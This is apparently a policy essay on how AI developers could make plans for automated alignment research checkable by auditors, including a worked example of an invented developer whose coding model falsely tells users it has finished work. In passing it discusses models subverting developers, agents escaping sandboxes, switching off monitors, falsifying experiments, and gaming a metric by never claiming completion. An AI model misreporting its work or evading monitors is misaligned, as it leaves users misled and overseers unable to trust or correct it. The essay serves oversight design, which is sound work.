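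The larger weakness is that disclosure does not prevent a release. Anthropic could publish a report that concludes the risk is too high and release the model the next day. Anthropic also writes the report itself. Version 3.0 guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer with access to secrets could damage the company unfairly, and that independent reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. He says Anthropic is trying to begin regular reviews before they are required.

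### Auditors and scorecards

Shah would prefer to have a few outside experts study a company closely for a long time. He thinks good decisions about AI depend on many details that no rule can anticipate. People who spend months inside a company can learn those details without sharing all of its staff's biases, then publish a redacted version of what they find. Wiblin compared this to central banks, whose experts are in constant contact with the banks they supervise, and Shah said that was almost exactly the model he wanted.

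When he spoke, he was unsure whether such audits were politically possible. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let in outside assessors, so companies proved more willing than he expected. But the companies chose these assessors and can end the arrangements, and the assessors cannot stop a release. An audit can also show a rival that a company is careful today, but not that it will still be careful in a year.

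Shah suggested detailed scorecards as a second-best option, and said working on them would be one of his top two choices if he changed careers. His favorite is AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone, perhaps half-time. It rates companies on how well they guard against catastrophic and existential risks. Stein-Perlman reads their policies and test reports closely enough to base a judgment on a single sentence. Shah says he believes at least some of Stein-Perlman's conclusions, which is unusual for him with a scorecard.

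A scorecard's author can change the criteria as the evidence changes. In 2023, a scorecard might have credited a company for adding alignment texts to its training data, and later for filtering them out. If companies came to accept a scorecard as fair, they might compete to be rated the safest. But Shah was not sure that AI Lab Watch was doing anything useful yet. His argument about rules also applies to published criteria, because a company can learn to score well without becoming safer. A scorecard that draws only on public documents also cannot show what a company leaves out of them.

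### What a law can and cannot fix

Law is the only one of these options that a company cannot abandon by itself. It would also address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, since rivals in the same country would have to follow the same rule. According to GovAI, 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these voluntary frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says these laws require developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky does not think governments have come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

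Laws can go out of date just as companies' promises can, and they are usually harder to change. Thomas considers it a kind of success that Anthropic first tried precise thresholds voluntarily, because they worked badly and no legislature had yet made them law. Karnofsky would therefore have the law require developers to make a convincing case that their models are safe, in a system modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, but let developers choose the methods.

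Someone would still have to decide which cases are convincing. Mowshowitz does not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own cases, but he worries that a government with an arbitrary veto over models could use it as leverage against a company. He thinks nobody has found a process that people could trust with the decision. Anthropic recommends independent third parties, and wants countries to agree on standards of evidence so that they do not compete by lowering those standards. Until countries agree, a company that must wait under one country's law could lose its lead to a rival in another.

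## What an accountable plan would state

A regulator or auditor deciding whether a company's safety case is convincing can only compare what the company did with what it wrote down beforehand. Developers have so far written down too little about automated alignment research to allow that comparison. A better plan would state what the regulator or auditor needs to know to make the decision.

### What a checker needs to know

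An accountable plan would state the pace of AI progress it assumes, because a schedule that suits slowly improving models may be useless if they improve twice as fast. An auditor checking a year later whether the company's AI agents did the alignment research it announced would need to know that assumption. Published assumptions can still mislead readers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that METR reviewed a public and a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anyone who relied on the public version would have expected to have more time.

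The company should also state its assumptions about risk. A developer of dangerous AI takes a risk by using its models freely, since they might work against it, but also by holding them back while less careful rivals continue. Two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions because they weigh these risks differently, and an outsider can't judge either decision without knowing how the company weighed the risks.

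For each task that the company gives to AI, the auditor needs to know what quality the work must reach. She also needs to know what evidence would let agents work without a person approving each step. The work might meet the quality standard for months under close supervision and still give the company no good reason to end that supervision.

A plan should state resources as a share of a specified total. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring is a share of "the inference compute being monitored", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That is the computing power that runs the monitored models, not all of OpenAI's compute. The plan should also give the date at which the total is measured. Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, includes a proposal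 to cap spending on compute for AI research at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. As companies grow, a cap with a fixed base becomes stricter every year, while a guaranteed minimum with a fixed base becomes weaker, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge did.

Finally, the auditor needs to know which results count as success and failure, what the company will do if the work fails, who checks, and how the company records changes to the plan. Anthropic's roadmap shows that a specific action and a deadline can be enough to make a promise checkable. After finishing a report on customer data on March 29, 2026, Anthropic promised to announce within six weeks whether it would set a follow-up goal. On May 5, five days before the deadline, it announced that it would not. Outsiders cannot check its reason, which was that other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

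Outsiders have written example plans, but they cover only some of the fields. Hobbhahn's list of measures for short timelines has no budget or acceptable level of risk. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, includes a process for updates and separate thresholds for general ability and for particular hazards. Many of its details are placeholders, so a company could copy the structure and fill in thresholds it never expects to reach.

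### One entry, written in full

Larch is an invented developer. Its coding model sometimes tells users that it has finished work when it hasn't. In January 2027, an outside evaluator gives the model 2,000 programming tasks and counts 120 such false reports, or 6%. Larch then publishes this entry in its plan.

| Field | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Our models will improve at most twice as fast in 2027 as in 2025. They will make honest mistakes in this research but will not sabotage it. If we learn that either assumption is wrong, we will revise this entry within 30 days. |
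| Task and bar | AI agents will devise and test changes to training that reduce false reports. Staff will choose the tests and decide which changes we adopt. Every month, staff will repeat a random tenth of the agents' experiments, and at least 95% must give the same result. |
| Trigger for handing over | Agents may run experiments without prior approval once they have solved at least 45 of 50 past research problems whose answers they have never seen, and found at least 18 of 20 mistakes that staff planted in research reports. |
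| Resources | In every quarter of 2027, this work will get at least 2% of the compute we use for everything except serving customers, including the compute that runs the agents. Twelve full-time staff will review the agents' work. |
| Success and failure | In December, the evaluator will repeat its count on 2,000 new tasks. The work has succeeded if the model makes at most 20 false reports and failed if it makes more than 40. Between those numbers, we will continue for six months under the same rules. |
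| If the work fails | Staff will again approve every experiment. We will not release a more capable coding model until a new count finds 40 false reports or fewer. |
| Who verifies | The evaluator writes the tasks, keeps them secret, reads our compute records and publishes its findings. We have paid for the whole year and cannot end the contract early. We may remove trade secrets from its report, but not a verdict. |
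| Revisions | We will keep every version online, with the date of each change, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. We will announce any change that lowers a bar 60 days before it takes effect. |

A year later, the evaluator counts 17 false reports, so Larch has met its success criterion. Staff repeated 150 experiments and got the same result in 146, or 97%, which also meets the threshold.

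Larch missed its promise on resources in the third quarter, when managers took chips from the project to finish training another model. Its compute records show shares of 2.3%, 2.1%, 1.4% and 2.2% for the four quarters. These average exactly 2%, so a promise about the yearly average would have hidden the shortfall.

It is unclear whether the agents met the trigger. In April they solved 45 of the 50 problems, exactly the number required, and Larch let them run experiments without approval. The evaluator then discovered that the answers to nine of the problems had appeared online before Larch trained the model. Larch treats its list of training data as a trade secret, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model had read those answers. If it had, only the other 41 problems count, and the agents solved 36 of those, or 88%, just below the 90% Larch required.

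The assumption about pace is also unclear because Larch did not name a measure. Its models improved between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast as in 2025, depending on which tests the evaluator uses. More access would settle the question about the trigger, but Larch would need to word the pace assumption more precisely to settle this one.

Sometimes neither is enough. In its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR reached an inconclusive verdict on Anthropic's early-warning threshold, explaining that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure about it.

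The 17 false reports are good evidence that the final training method works on tasks like the evaluator's, but they don't prove that Larch was right to give its agents freedom. The agents may have passed the April test by remembering answers, so Larch should repeat that test before it gives them a harder problem.

If the count had been 52, the work would have failed, and anyone could have checked whether Larch then released a more capable coding model anyway. When the consequence of failure is visible to the public, people can check it even if the evaluator loses its access.

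An entry like this suits research that people can check with a score or an experiment. For conceptual research, Larch could instead name outside reviewers in advance, plant mistakes in some of the arguments they read, and promise not to act on a conclusion that a majority of them rejected. An auditor could confirm that Larch followed this procedure, but not that the reviewers were right.

### Safety cases before training continues

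*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, long used in safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

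OpenAI's proposal covers several parts of an accountable plan, especially what happens when something goes wrong. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports that a second staff member looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, the company pauses every affected run. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and notify anyone outside the company who was harmed.

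OpenAI's rule for alerts is the easiest part to audit. In August, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI expected its teams to pause the affected activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation was false. An auditor with the alert and training logs could count how often teams followed this rule.

But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. An AI system that does alignment research every day for a company's staff is an internal deployment. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before releasing a model to staff and before releasing it to the public. That closes part of the gap, but a review of whether a model is safe to use does not assess whether its research is correct.

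*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains why the gap is hard to close. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and describing its operating conditions. If the boundary is too narrow, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they can't control. Long doubts that these methods work for advanced AI. For an automated alignment researcher, a narrow boundary would include the agent and its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. A safety case with that boundary could show that the agent won't escape, but it would not cover an agent that stays in its sandbox and wrongly concludes that the next model is honest, which might be the more dangerous failure.

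In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aspire to but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He wants companies to record an incident whenever a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. Larch's entry also lacks such a requirement. If the sandbox blocked an agent's attempt to falsify an experiment, the entry would not require Larch to report it, though the attempt would be strong evidence against the assumption that agents do not sabotage the research.

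### Evaluators who can check a plan

Embedded evaluators could do the checking that Larch's entry requires, but OpenAI's first four have narrower jobs. Mowshowitz's account of the agreements describes them:

- Apollo Research will test four claims about whether models subvert their developers, including that training did not reward them for it.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within that run.
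- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

All of this is relevant to whether people can trust an automated alignment researcher. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the main job of the evaluator in Larch's entry. OpenAI's examples of what it shares include training data, source code and monitoring systems, but not its compute budget.

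Apollo's terms for publication are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

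Access to staff is more limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Those messages might be the only place where a manager explains why a project lost its chips. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

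Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. The UK's AI Security Institute is also working with developers on good practice during AI development, which could later inform formal standards. The institute does not seek to impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Either body could publish a common format for plans, which would let outsiders compare companies' shares of compute.

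### What the law makes companies publish

Developers could also make such promises in the frameworks on catastrophic risk that California and New York require them to publish. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to explain how its practices fit California's act and the European Union's code of practice. The processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to covered models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

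The framework covers automated alignment research as a source of danger. It would be relevant if OpenAI's automated researcher switched off its own monitor, but probably not if the researcher obediently ran bad experiments that persuaded staff to trust the next model. A duty to explain how a company manages catastrophic risk also does not require the company to publish which research it has handed to AI, how much compute that research gets, or what result would count as success.

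Legislators could add those items without choosing developers' research methods, but they would also have to decide which document the items belong in. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework, a separate policy, remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A company could therefore comply with the publication rules while keeping its most relevant promises in a document it can change more freely.

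### The three plans, field by field

The grades below apply only to automated alignment research. "Stated" means an outsider could use the published statement to hold the company to account. "Partial" means the company has published something relevant but left out a necessary part. "Missing" means it has published nothing an outsider could check. Google DeepMind's grade for verification is based on a passage of its safety framework, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), under which response plans go to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council for approval.

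| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about pace and risk | Partial: expects an automated researcher by March 2028, but gives no estimate of the risk | Partial: calls automation plausible by early 2027 and publishes risk estimates, but its public report understated the acceleration | Stated: five assumptions about AI progress, with evidence |
| Tasks and the bar for each | Partial: defines an intern's tasks, but has no bar for alignment work | Partial: has tested the most tasks, but has no bar for relying on the results | Partial: names tasks without a bar |
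| Trigger for handing over | Missing: a date, but no condition for trusting the system's alignment research | Partial: a threshold for automated research, which does not settle what Claude may take over | Missing: expects to adapt when such systems arrive |
| Resources | Missing: no share for alignment research | Partial: 14 days in which a new model may do safety research but not capabilities research, and no share of compute | Missing: no share |
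| Success and failure criteria | Missing: measures whether agents finish tasks, not whether models become safer | Missing: retired its only alignment goal | Missing: none |
| What happens on failure | Partial: vetoes and automatic pauses in training, nothing for alignment research that proves wrong | Partial: promises to delay in some cases, but judges the conditions itself | Missing: might slow down if unprepared, without defining "unprepared" |
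| Who verifies | Partial: four outside assessors, none of whom checks OpenAI's commitments | Partial: METR publishes assessments, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence | Missing: internal councils |
| How revisions are logged | Missing: reworded its 2028 target without marking the changes | Stated: a dated public log with reasons and old versions | Partial: explained in July 2026 how its work had changed since 2024 |

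Some of these grades would be easy to raise. Anthropic could write an entry like Larch's for any of the alignment failures its agents have worked on, and OpenAI could report its agents' alignment work separately. Google DeepMind has explained its assumptions better than the others, and could also state which observations would make it abandon them. Success criteria for the most important alignment work would be much harder to write.

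### What could go wrong with such a plan

One objection is that disclosure helps rivals, which was part of Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's report. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but thought that speeding up other developers would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a good reason to protect research methods, but Larch's entry reveals none. A share of compute does not reveal the total, and the evaluator's tasks stay secret because publishing them would ruin the test.

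METR also showed how to limit the damage when a company redacts evidence. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though KSL reports that they give it access and free use of their models.

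Companies might also write plans whose tests they are sure to pass. Westover expects this of safety cases, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to approve. He thinks companies would probably continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He would rather restrict AI research now, for example by barring companies from using any model for that research until six months after making it. He also compares a promise to stop once things become dangerous to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might be slower than expected.

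His objection is strong for the hardest cases, but some protections help in narrower ones. Larch published its starting point of 120 false reports, so readers can see that its goal of 20 is ambitious, which it would not be from a starting point of 25. The evaluator, not Larch, writes the tasks. A dissent like the one OpenAI requires would also help, especially if the company published it. A government could also impose Westover's six-month wait on a company that publishes a plan, which would give people more time to check the agents' work.

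Exact numbers can also give a false impression of how much is known. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration vary widely with the method, and the central figures have changed quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, a later system card at about 1.7, and METR at about 1.9, all within roughly six weeks. A plan that relied on the first figure would have needed revision almost immediately.

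Larch's numbers are also uncertain. A model that makes false reports on exactly 1% of all possible tasks would, by chance, make more than 20 in over 40% of random sets of 2,000 tasks. Larch therefore set its failure line at 40, which such a model would almost never cross, and lets the work continue if the count falls between 20 and 40.

Larch's entry has a worse flaw, which no margin of error would reveal. A model that never tells users it has finished a task makes no false reports, so the agents could meet the criterion by training the model never to say so. Larch would have to add a second requirement, for instance that the model correctly reports at least 95% of the tasks it does finish. If Larch made that change in June, outsiders could see from the log what the entry originally said and why Larch changed it.
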